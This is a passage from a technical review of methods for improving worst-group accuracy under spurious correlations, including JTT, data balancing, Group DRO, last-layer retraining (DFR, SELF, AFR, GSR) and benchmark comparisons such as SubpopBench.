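The first model's error set on Waterbirds contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, a minority group. But they made up only 19% of the set. About half of the set was waterbirds on water, for which the background is a correct clue. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model gets the waterbirds on water wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class.

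Liu and colleagues' breakdown by group lets us estimate how much of each error set belongs to the rarer class. Waterbirds are 23% of the training data but about 71% of the error set. Blond people are 15% of CelebA and about 85% of its error set. On CivilComments, toxic comments are 11% of the data and about 96% of the error set, which suggests that the first model labeled almost everything non-toxic. JTT therefore works largely as class balancing, and almost entirely so on CivilComments. Liu and colleagues also mention that simple label balancing does about as well as Group DRO on that dataset.

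Two of their other experiments fit this reading. When they removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they used the true group labels to upweight only the examples that contradict the correlation, they got 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT. The particular images mattered little, since replacing each one with a random image from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

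*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) attributes the remaining gap between methods like JTT and methods that use true group labels to inaccurate guesses about group membership. More accurate guesses would let a developer weight all four groups separately, which is not possible with a single error set.

JTT also depends on stopping the first model at the right time. On Waterbirds, training it for 40 to 60 epochs gave good results, and shorter or longer training gave worse ones. Updating the error set every 10 epochs during the second training run lowered worst-group accuracy to 77.1%, but updating it every 50 epochs did no harm.

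### Simple balancing against complex methods

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) ran all of these methods under the same conditions. It trained each method on each dataset with 50 random combinations of settings, five times per combination, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
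|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class upsampling | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsetting | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group upsampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsetting | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

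The most important result is in the first row, where ERM reached 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 47.2% in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, who tried three pairs of learning rate and penalty. The wider hyperparameter search probably explains most of this gain of more than 30 points, which is about as large as the gain Liu and colleagues reported for JTT.

The 75% result does not hold in this comparison, where the same calculation gives an average of about 6% and JTT scores below ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI. The 6% figure is unreliable, because the gap between ERM and Group DRO on Waterbirds is now only 1.6 points and JTT's results on CelebA have a standard deviation of 7.7 points. But class upsampling, which also needs no group labels for training and has two fewer settings to tune, did at least as well as JTT on three datasets and was 0.3 points behind on the fourth.

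Group DRO has the best average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsetting averages 82.2% and Group DRO 81.3%, and the three methods that train with group labels did not differ significantly in a statistical test. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too blunt for MultiNLI. Because few of its sentences contain a negation word, subsetting throws away most of the data to remove a weak correlation, while Group DRO can adjust its weights more gently.

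Their experiments also support the theory about subsampling. With a weak penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group upsampling and 10.3 for Group DRO, but by only 1.5 for group subsetting. Group subsetting is also the fastest of the seven methods to train, and they recommend trying it first.

Surprisingly, 224 images are enough for the best Waterbirds score in the table. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either the benchmark tasks are too easy or the methods that keep all the data use it poorly. Pretraining probably helps too, since the network has already learned general visual features from a much larger collection of images. A task with inputs very different from ordinary photographs might need more than 56 examples per group.

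### When class balancing lowers worst-group accuracy

Class balancing is attractive because it needs only the labels a project already has, but the choice of technique matters a great deal. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues examined this in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) by fine-tuning the image network ConvNeXt-V2 and the language model BERT with standard settings, no early stopping and three random seeds.

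On CelebA and CivilComments, class upsampling and upweighting raised worst-group accuracy at first, but it then collapsed to no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the network memorizes the minority group within the rarer class. Over their 20 epochs on CelebA, upsampling shows each blond man about 67 times and each non-blond person about 12 times. Idrissi and colleagues got 82.9% worst-group accuracy from class upsampling on CelebA, but they used validation group labels to choose the settings and the stopping point.

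Subsetting avoided the collapse on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds, because it shrinks the larger class and only Waterbirds has a small group there. In CelebA, the only very small group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class. Subsetting keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, the larger class is landbirds, and only 184 of them are on water. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves about 56 landbirds on water.

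A developer without group labels can't check for such a group directly. The rule is also incomplete, because Idrissi and colleagues got their worst result on CivilComments, 10 points below ERM. By this rule, subsetting should be safe there, since both groups of non-toxic comments are large.

LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise called mixture balancing, which discards examples from the larger class until the imbalance reaches a chosen ratio, such as 2:1, and then upsamples the rarer class until the two are balanced. It was the best technique on Waterbirds (81.1% at 2:1) and CivilComments (77.6% at 3:1), while plain subsetting remained the best on CelebA (74.1%). The ratio has to be chosen, but on these datasets choosing it by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, gave the same ratios as choosing it with group labels.

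Balancing also changes the effect of model size. LaBonte and colleagues compared pretrained networks from about 3 million to about 100 million parameters. With a suitable balancing technique, worst-group accuracy generally rose with size, by up to 12 points among networks that fit the training data perfectly and up to 40 among those that didn't. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable technique, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as size increased, most severely on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose with size in every case, so a developer who checks only the average would miss the problem.

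These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that wider networks did worse on CelebA's worst group, but that experiment trained small networks from scratch. The benefit of size also varies between pretrained networks. For ResNets on CelebA, class balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size, but larger networks did no better than smaller ones.

### Labels in training and in model selection

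The table shows which labels the experiments above used for training and which for choosing settings and stopping points.

| Method | Training | Model selection |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | class | group |
| Class balancing | class | group in Idrissi and colleagues; fixed settings in LaBonte and colleagues, except the mixture ratio |
| Group balancing | class and group | group |
| Group DRO | class and group | group |
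| JTT | class | group |

Even the strong ERM results of Idrissi and colleagues depend on group labels, which they used to pick the best of 50 hyperparameter combinations. When they selected by average validation accuracy instead, every method lost between 10 and 24 points of worst-group accuracy. JTT needs fewer group labels than Group DRO because it uses them only for the validation set, which is smaller than the training set, but someone still has to identify the spurious attribute before tuning can start.

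### Reruns from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often repeat results from earlier ones. For example, *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes its Group DRO results on Waterbirds and CelebA from Sagawa and colleagues, and its JTT results from Liu and colleagues. *SAGE* (2026) lists JTT results for the same datasets that exactly match Liu and colleagues' 2021 figures.

Copying results from different papers into one table can show a gap between methods that no experiment found. A table in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists group upsampling at 87.6% on Waterbirds and Group DRO at 91.4%. The upsampling figure matches the one from Idrissi and colleagues, and the Group DRO figure matches the one from Sagawa and colleagues. When Idrissi and colleagues ran both methods, Group DRO scored 87.1%, slightly below upsampling.

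In 2025, Hill and colleagues repeated the balancing comparison with another image network, Swin-Tiny. The balancing technique again greatly affected worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA but hardly changed average accuracy. This supports the 2024 findings, although LaBonte and Hill worked on both studies.

In 2026, Gourabathina and colleagues tested the older methods on hospital records. On GRACE, a registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, ERM tuned without group labels had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%, ahead of Group DRO at 90.8% and JTT at 90.2%. On MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive-care records, Group DRO reached 76.2%, ERM 72.1% and JTT 71.9%. The groups are under-represented patients, defined by age, gender or race, so these results are only indirect evidence about spurious correlations. But they show that a method far ahead of ERM on CelebA can fall behind it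 on other datasets.

### Known attributes and complete groups

In the four standard benchmarks, the developer knows the spurious attribute, and every group appears in the training data. The usual versions have only four or six groups. The methods depend on these conditions to different degrees.

The results of Group DRO and group balancing depend on how the data is divided into groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compares several ways of dividing the same data, using datasets that include CelebA and CivilComments. Some divisions improved on the baseline, while others lowered worst-group accuracy. Group DRO also has trouble with overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues had to train it on four broad groups in CivilComments, although they evaluated it on 16 overlapping ones.

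Finer groups can be too small to learn from. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) groups lung scans by gender and diagnosis, and one group has only five training examples. According to the study, Group DRO can put nearly all its weight on a single hard group when the dataset is small and the step size for the group weights is high. To counter this, the study adds a penalty that keeps the weights closer to equal.

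None of the methods can directly correct for a group with no training examples. Upsampling has no examples to repeat, JTT's first model has none to misclassify, and Group DRO has no loss to measure for that group. If every camel in the training data stands on sand, the data contain no evidence that the sand is irrelevant. LaBonte and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from their conclusions.

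The examples within a group can also change after training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this on Waterbirds by changing which species make up the minority group. Worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the existing methods it compared, even though the labels, backgrounds and four groups stayed the same.

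## Benchmark experiments that retrain only the last layer

Last-layer retraining refits only the final linear classifier, whereas the methods in the previous section update the whole network. Retraining the last layer can work only if the network has learned the core feature despite the spurious correlation, and makes mistakes because the last layer gives the spurious feature too much weight.

### Evidence that ERM learns the core feature

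In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50s with ERM on three versions of Waterbirds, in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% and 100% of the images. They then tested each network on ordinary test images and on images with the background replaced by plain grey.

| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
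|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last column hardly changes. Even the network trained without any minority examples recognized birds on a grey background about as well as the one trained on balanced data.

Pretraining weakens this evidence, since the network could already tell many birds apart. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks without pretraining on two-part images. The top half showed the spurious attribute, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed the core feature, which came from a pair that was harder to tell apart, either handwritten 7s and 9s, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks. When the two halves agreed in every training image, the networks used only the top digit and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. But a new linear classifier, fitted to the same networks' features on group-balanced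 data, still distinguished 7s from 9s and coats from dresses with high accuracy, though not cars from trucks, the hardest pair. When the halves agreed in 99% of the training images or fewer, the new classifier came close to the best possible accuracy on all three pairs.

Retraining the last layer partly solves the problem of a group with no training examples. Even if every camel in the training set stands on sand, a few held-out images of camels on grass can correct the last layer, as long as the network's features describe the camel.

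### The DFR procedure

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this finding into deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the network with ERM on the training set, without any balancing.
2. Discard the last layer, run the held-out examples through the remaining layers once, and store the resulting features (2,048 numbers per image for a ResNet-50).
3. Keep all held-out examples from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from every other group.
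4. Fit a logistic regression to the features of this balanced set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1 and features f(xᵢ) for m examples, step 4 is

minimize (1/m) · Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ w·f(xᵢ))) + λ · Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The second term is an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. This penalty helps because there are usually fewer balanced examples than features. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so each regression uses 532 images. The penalty strength λ is the only setting to tune.

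The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The Group DRO figures come from earlier papers.

| | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

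DFR roughly matches Group DRO on three datasets and is 3 points behind on MultiNLI, without group labels for the training set. But the comparison favors DFR in one respect, because DFR fits weights on the validation data, while Group DRO uses that data only to choose settings. On Waterbirds, this gives DFR 133 images of waterbirds on land in addition to the 56 in the training set. The ERM baseline for CelebA is also weak. DFR's gain would be about 9 points instead of 41 if the baseline were the 79.7% that Idrissi and colleagues got from a well-tuned ERM model.

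Refitting the last layer also can't do everything full training can. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and tested it on images whose shape suggests one class and whose texture suggests another. It classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%.

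### What full-network training adds to the features

If the problem is in the last layer, methods such as Group DRO may work by improving that layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by training networks with several methods and then applying DFR to each network. On Waterbirds, DFR raised the ERM network from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the Group DRO network went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no method's features beat ERM's by more than 1 to 2 points after DFR.

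Early stopping and the L2 penalty also mattered mainly for the last layer. Group DRO models that had deteriorated late in training recovered after DFR. On CelebA, training with no L2 penalty gave the worst result before the refit and the best after it. A developer who plans to refit the last layer can therefore do much less tuning of the full training run.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, found the same pattern with newer training methods. Four variants differed by 12.2 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before the refit and by 1.25 points after. They conclude that developers should compare saved versions of a network (checkpoints) after refitting each one. On CelebA, refitting a single checkpoint gave 86.9%, while refitting several and keeping the best on validation data gave 89.3%. Randomly chosen checkpoints did no worse, at 89.9%, so trying several seems to matter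 more than which ones are tried.

Pretraining affected the features much more than the choice of robust training method did. When Izmailov and colleagues trained only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, it reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. They therefore warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. Fine-tuning helped more consistently on satellite photographs and chest X-rays, which look less like the pretraining images. DFR often brought no gain on the chest X-rays, which is one reason to doubt these methods on medical images.

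### Class-balanced retraining

DFR needs group labels for the held-out set. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) first tested how balanced that set has to be. On CelebA, they started with 92 held-out images from each group and replaced blond men with blond women, keeping the total constant. They did the equivalent on the other benchmarks. With a quarter of the original worst-group examples, retraining still achieved an average of 67% of the full improvement over ERM.

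This suggested trying class-balanced last-layer retraining, which draws held-out examples equally from each class and ignores groups. The table compares it with the other methods LaBonte and colleagues ran, including SELF, which the next subsection explains. They trained their class-balanced ERM model on the training and held-out data together.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
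|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Last layer, class-balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF, random points | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| SELF, by disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Class balancing nearly matches DFR on Waterbirds and CivilComments but not on CelebA or MultiNLI. MultiNLI's classes are already the same size, so balancing them changes nothing. The Waterbirds result is weak evidence about ordinary data because the held-out images come from that benchmark's balanced validation set.

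LaBonte and colleagues also tried the method without a separate held-out set. They trained with class-balanced ERM on 95% of the data and refitted the last layer on the other 5%. This beat class-balanced ERM on all the data by up to 17 points on three benchmarks but did worse on MultiNLI. They used no group labels, even for model selection, and called the result a "free lunch". The gain puzzled them because both parts of the data had the same group imbalance.

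### SELF

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) tries to find minority examples in the held-out set without group labels. Its best version overall compares the finished ERM model with a copy saved early in training. For each held-out example, it measures how far apart the two models' class probabilities p and q are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p · log(p/q), summing over the classes

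If the finished model assigns a class 90% probability and the early one assigns it 40%, the divergence in a two-class task is 0.55. With 90% and 80%, it is only 0.04. SELF selects the n examples with the largest divergence, obtains class labels for them from annotators, and trains the existing last layer a little further on them with class balancing. It needed labels for less than 3% of the held-out data, and as few as 20 examples in some cases. Choosing n still requires some validation examples with group labels.

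Selecting the examples that the model gets wrong, as JTT does, reached only 62.7% on CivilComments, compared with 79.1% for selecting by disagreement. LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on this dataset falls during training, so the early model does better on the minority. Selecting by disagreement doesn't depend on which model is better. Misclassified examples can also be too hard to learn from. On MultiNLI, the refitted layer's accuracy on the selected examples was as low as 0%.

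The row for random points is the main reason to be cautious about SELF. Further training on a small random sample did slightly better than training on points selected by disagreement on CivilComments, and came within 4 points of it on CelebA, where the random version's standard deviation was 6.4 points. Selection by disagreement was well ahead only on MultiNLI. Much of SELF's gain therefore seems to come from brief, class-balanced training of the last layer.

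### Automatic feature reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, keep all the held-out examples and weight them instead. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains with ERM on 80% of the training set. It then refits the last layer on the other 20%, giving each example i the weight

μᵢ ∝ (1/n_y) · e^(−γ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the ERM model gives the correct class, n_y is the number of held-out examples in that class, and γ controls how strongly AFR favors badly predicted examples. The examples have to be held out because a network that fits its training data gives every training example a p near 1, which would make the exponential factor nearly the same for all of them.

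A fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains about 736 landbirds and 223 waterbirds. With γ = 4, two of these images might get the following weights before AFR scales them all to sum to 1:

- A landbird on land with p = 0.95 gets (1/736) · e^(−3.8) = 0.00003.
- A waterbird on land with p = 0.20 gets (1/223) · e^(−0.8) = 0.00201.

The second weight is 66 times the first, the product of a class factor of 3.3 and an exponential factor of 20. Group balancing, which requires knowing the groups, would make the second image's weight 62 times the first's.

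Real predictions vary within each group, so the balance is less exact. At γ = 4.4, the four Waterbirds groups each received between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although their shares of the training images range from 1% to 73%. To limit overfitting, AFR also adds a penalty of λ times the squared distance between the new last layer and the old one. Qiu and colleagues used validation group labels to choose γ and λ, but on Waterbirds every γ they tried from 0 to 30 gave a large improvement over ERM.

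AFR reached 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. Without training a second network, it scored 3.7 points above JTT's published result on Waterbirds and within a point of JTT's results on the other three.

On CelebA, no value of γ balances the groups, because the ERM model also does poorly on blond women, who outnumber blond men 16 to 1 and so receive most of the extra weight. With true group-balanced weights, the same procedure reached 86%. Qiu and colleagues then trained a neural network to find the most balanced weights possible from the ERM predictions and class labels, and it couldn't balance the groups either. JTT also uses only these predictions and labels, so it probably has the same limit.

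### Why last-layer retraining helps

In December 2025, Hill and colleagues, including two of the three researchers behind the "free lunch" result, tried to explain it. They first hypothesized that long training causes neural collapse, in which the features of all examples in a class move toward the class average. The majority group dominates that average, so the ERM classifier would be biased. Held-out examples don't collapse, so gradient descent on them might approach a max-margin classifier that treats the groups more equally.

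To test the first part, they compared the spread of features within classes with the spread between class averages. For K classes, the measure is

(1/K) · tr(Σ_within · Σ_between⁺)

where the Σs are covariance matrices, ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Full collapse would bring it to zero. Computing it exactly for Waterbirds would take 150 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated it with random vectors, which takes about 2 megabytes. After a drop in the first few epochs, the measure stayed roughly constant on all four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data were also within a factor of ten of each other.

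The evidence for the second part, that large margins explain the gains, was also weak. If they did, groups with larger minimum margins on the held-out data should have had higher test accuracy, but the correlations between the two ranged from −0.14 to 0.53. The retrained layers were also still far from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps, as noted in the section on theory.

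Hill and colleagues then tested whether the balance of the held-out data was responsible. They defined the group ratio as the size of the minority group divided by that of the majority group, and set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 in both the training and the held-out data. They kept the classes balanced and the total amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ERM models on the held-out examples.

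Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the training data, and it did worse than ERM when the ratio was lower. A last layer refitted at a given ratio performed much like an ERM model trained entirely at that ratio. The correlation between the two methods' worst-group accuracies averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments. It was weaker on CelebA (0.74) and MultiNLI (0.80), and one of the five CelebA coefficients was only 0.35. Each coefficient was computed from only a few ratios, so the direct comparison of ERM and retraining is the stronger evidence.

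The pattern also held without class balancing. On each of the four datasets, last-layer retraining was either worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it.

This explains most of the "free lunch". LaBonte and colleagues had compared their method with an ERM model that used class upsampling. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* later showed that class upsampling can collapse on CelebA and CivilComments. Refitting the last layer repaired damage from the upsampling. Hill and colleagues attribute the gain on Waterbirds to the better-balanced validation images. That accounts for the results in the table above, but not for the gain LaBonte and colleagues reported when they split only the training set.

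Class-balanced retraining of the last layer brought badly balanced ERM models up to the level of the best class-balanced ones, so a developer who chose the wrong balancing technique can fix the model without retraining the whole network. In three combinations of techniques, retraining beat every ERM model by at least one standard deviation, but each result used only three random seeds, so this could easily be chance.

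### Held-out data with the training imbalance

A held-out set chosen at random has the same imbalance as the training set. According to these results, refitting the last layer on it without correcting for that imbalance should help little or not at all.

The developer therefore has to improve the balance of the held-out data. Class balancing requires no extra labels, but whether it helps depends on which class contains the rarest group. AFR and SELF can improve the balance further without using group labels for fitting, though the CelebA results show that they may not balance it fully.

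Group labels on the held-out set are the most reliable option, and Hill and colleagues think DFR, which uses them, is probably the upper limit for retraining methods that don't. However, the held-out set may contain few minority examples. A random fifth of the Waterbirds training set has about 11 waterbirds on land, which leaves DFR with 44 images. A later section describes tests of DFR with as few as eight examples per group. If a project can collect new minority examples, the held-out set is a good place for them because a small number can change its balance considerably.

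### Better weights than equal ones

Equal group sizes are not always best. In Hill and colleagues' experiment, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns the weights instead of fixing them in advance. Its method, GSR, trains the network on 90% of the training set and refits the last layer on the other 10%, which needs no group labels. A separate, group-labelled target set guides the weights. For each refitting example i, GSR estimates how the loss on a target group would change if that example counted slightly more:

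−(gradient of the target loss)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of example i's loss)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the refitting loss. If the result is negative, giving the example more weight would lower the target loss, so GSR increases its weight. It then refits the layer and repeats the calculation, concentrating on the groups with the highest loss. Inverting H would take far too much computation for a whole network but is feasible for one linear layer. Leaving H out lowered average worst-group accuracy from 82.5% to 79.4%.

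GSR averages 1 point above the published DFR results, which average 81.5%. It is 3.8 points ahead on MultiNLI and 1.6 ahead on CivilComments, ties on Waterbirds, and is 1.3 behind on CelebA. In the best models, the groups had unequal total weights, and weights also varied widely within each group. GSR's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the class labels in the refitting data were wrong, because the method gave nearly zero weight to most of the mislabelled minority examples. Careful annotation therefore matters most for the target set. GSR also needs another group-labelled set for model selection, since it can overfit the target data.

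A small held-out set may also need a stronger class weight than the usual ratio of class sizes. Stromberg and colleagues, whose formula appears in the section on theory, tested this on CelebA by predicting straight hair, which 21% of the images show. Three directions captured 99% of the variance in the network's features, so they set the number of features in the formula to three. The usual weight is 3.8, and the formula gives almost the same value for 1,000 held-out images but 5.3 for 20. With 20 images, the larger weight clearly improved accuracy on the worse class, although it didn't exactly match the best weight. These tests involved unequal classes, not spurious correlations, so they support the formula only for class balancing.

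Whitening the features, the other recent correction to the last layer, added little to DFR outside Waterbirds.

### Testing the features with a linear probe

All of these methods fail if the frozen features don't contain the core feature, because retraining the last layer can't recover information that the earlier layers have discarded. The cars and trucks above are one example. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) gives a theoretical example by proving that, under its assumptions, a two-layer image network quickly learns the spurious feature while its representation of the core feature hardly changes from its random starting point. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that no substantial theory yet explains why ERM so often learns both the spurious and core features.

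A linear probe can test the condition before a developer commits to any of these methods. A probe is a linear classifier fitted to frozen features to test what information they contain, and DFR is itself a probe. The developer runs a small set of group-labelled examples through the network once, fits a logistic regression to equal numbers from each group, and measures worst-group accuracy on other labelled examples. The test set must be separate because a probe with 2,048 features can fit almost any labels on a few hundred examples.

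If the probe does much better on the worst group than the network's own last layer, the network's representation contains the core feature and retraining is worth trying. If the probe does poorly, the representation may lack the core feature, or the probe may have had too few examples. Refitting the probe on half the examples helps to distinguish these cases. If accuracy is still rising as examples are added, more labels may solve the problem. If it has levelled off at a low value, the project probably needs a different pretrained network or a method that changes the earlier layers.

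Two further probes are easy to add once the labels exist. The developer can fit one to the pretrained network before fine-tuning, to check whether training on the project's own data improved the features. The other predicts the spurious attribute instead of the label. Izmailov and colleagues fitted probes of this kind and found that fine-tuning made gender harder to predict from the features of many networks on CelebA, but left the background about as easy to predict on Waterbirds. DFR can therefore succeed while the spurious feature is still present, as long as the new last layer gives it little weight.

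The probe's examples must include some that break the correlation. On a random sample of Waterbirds training images, a probe could reach 95% average accuracy from the background alone, even if the features contained no information about the birds.

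## Comparisons of many methods under one protocol

Most of the results so far come from the researchers who developed each method, and many of their comparisons use figures copied from earlier papers. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) compared 11,488 results for models of satellite images from 152 papers and found that scores for the same model, benchmark and type of evaluation differed by up to 45.2 points, although a new random seed typically changes a score by only about 1 point.

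Independent comparisons rerun every method. Many follow the protocol of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which compared nine methods for making classifiers work on new kinds of data. Every method gets the same number of random hyperparameter combinations, usually 16, and the same rule for choosing the best one. The researchers then repeat the best run with several random seeds. Idrissi and colleagues used a similar protocol with 50 combinations, but only on the four standard benchmarks.

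### SubpopBench and four kinds of shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. Their collection, SubpopBench, adds other photographs, hospital notes and three sets of chest X-rays to the four standard benchmarks. It separates four kinds of difference between training and test data, several of which can occur in one dataset:

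- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute predicts the label in training but not in the test data.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some attribute values are rare in training, whatever the label.
- **Class imbalance:** some labels are rare in training.
- **Attribute generalization:** an attribute value in the test data never occurs in training.

To measure the strength of a spurious correlation, Yang and colleagues use the normalized mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

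2 · I(A; Y) / (H(A) + H(Y))

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty about the attribute or the label alone. The result is 0 when the attribute and label are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. Calculated from the group counts, it is 0.67 for Waterbirds and 0.11 for CelebA.

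The next table shows worst-group accuracy when the developer has no group labels, not even for model selection. Methods that need groups treat each class as a group, so Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst class. CRT (classifier retraining) refits the last layer with balanced sampling.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MultiNLI | MIMIC-CXR | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 66.4% | 68.6% | 59.9% |
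| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 65.1% | 64.9% | 60.1% |
| Resampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 64.1% | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| CRT | 76.3% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 65.4% | 68.1% | 66.1% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 63.8% | 67.1% | 66.2% |

The gains are uneven across datasets, which the averages don't show. DFR gains a total of 81 points over ERM on Waterbirds, CelebA and two of the X-ray datasets, CheXpert and CXRMultisite. It loses a net total of about 5 points on the other eight datasets and scores below ERM on six of them.

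The kind of shift explains much of this. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues balanced the training of either the last layer or the layers before it. Balancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlation and by 11.9 on those dominated by class imbalance. For attribute imbalance, balancing the last layer made no difference, while balancing the earlier layers gained 1.1 points. For attribute generalization, both lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The finding that ERM's features are good enough, which motivates last-layer retraining, therefore holds only for some kinds of shift.

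SubpopBench also shows that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of examples assigned to a class that belong to it. For example, a model that flags more patients as ill will catch more of the ill patients in every group, but more of those it flags will be healthy.

### Withdrawing the group labels

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) followed the SubpopBench protocol with group labels available throughout. Comparing its worst-group accuracies with those of Yang and colleagues gives an estimate of how much the labels help, though the runs were separate.

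| | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | NICO++ | CheXpert | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with group labels | 87.2% | 84.8% | 72.5% | 33.3% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
| Group DRO without | 68.3% | 73.1% | 61.5% | 31.1% | 74.7% | 83.1% |
| Resampling with group labels | 85.4% | 85.6% | 72.5% | 35.6% | 74.2% | 80.0% |
| Resampling without | 74.1% | 70.0% | 61.0% | 30.6% | 74.3% | 81.0% |

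Group labels add 11 to 19 points on the three standard benchmarks, but nothing on CheXpert or on MetaShift, a set of photos of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. On CheXpert, balancing the classes already improves on ERM by more than 30 points.

Most of the loss comes from removing group labels from the training data. When Yang and colleagues also removed them from the validation data, accuracy fell by less than 2 more points on average, because they selected models by worst-class accuracy. Across six datasets, stopping training when worst-class accuracy was highest gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point. Stopping when overall accuracy was highest gave a gap of 15.0 points, and 30.9 on CheXpert. Selecting by worst-class accuracy needs no extra annotation, so a project without group labels has little reason to select by overall accuracy. The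 rule is less reliable on CelebA, where the average loss was 5.0 points and varied widely between methods. It also doesn't measure how well the chosen model does on the worst group.

### SpuCo: slower attributes, more groups and more classes

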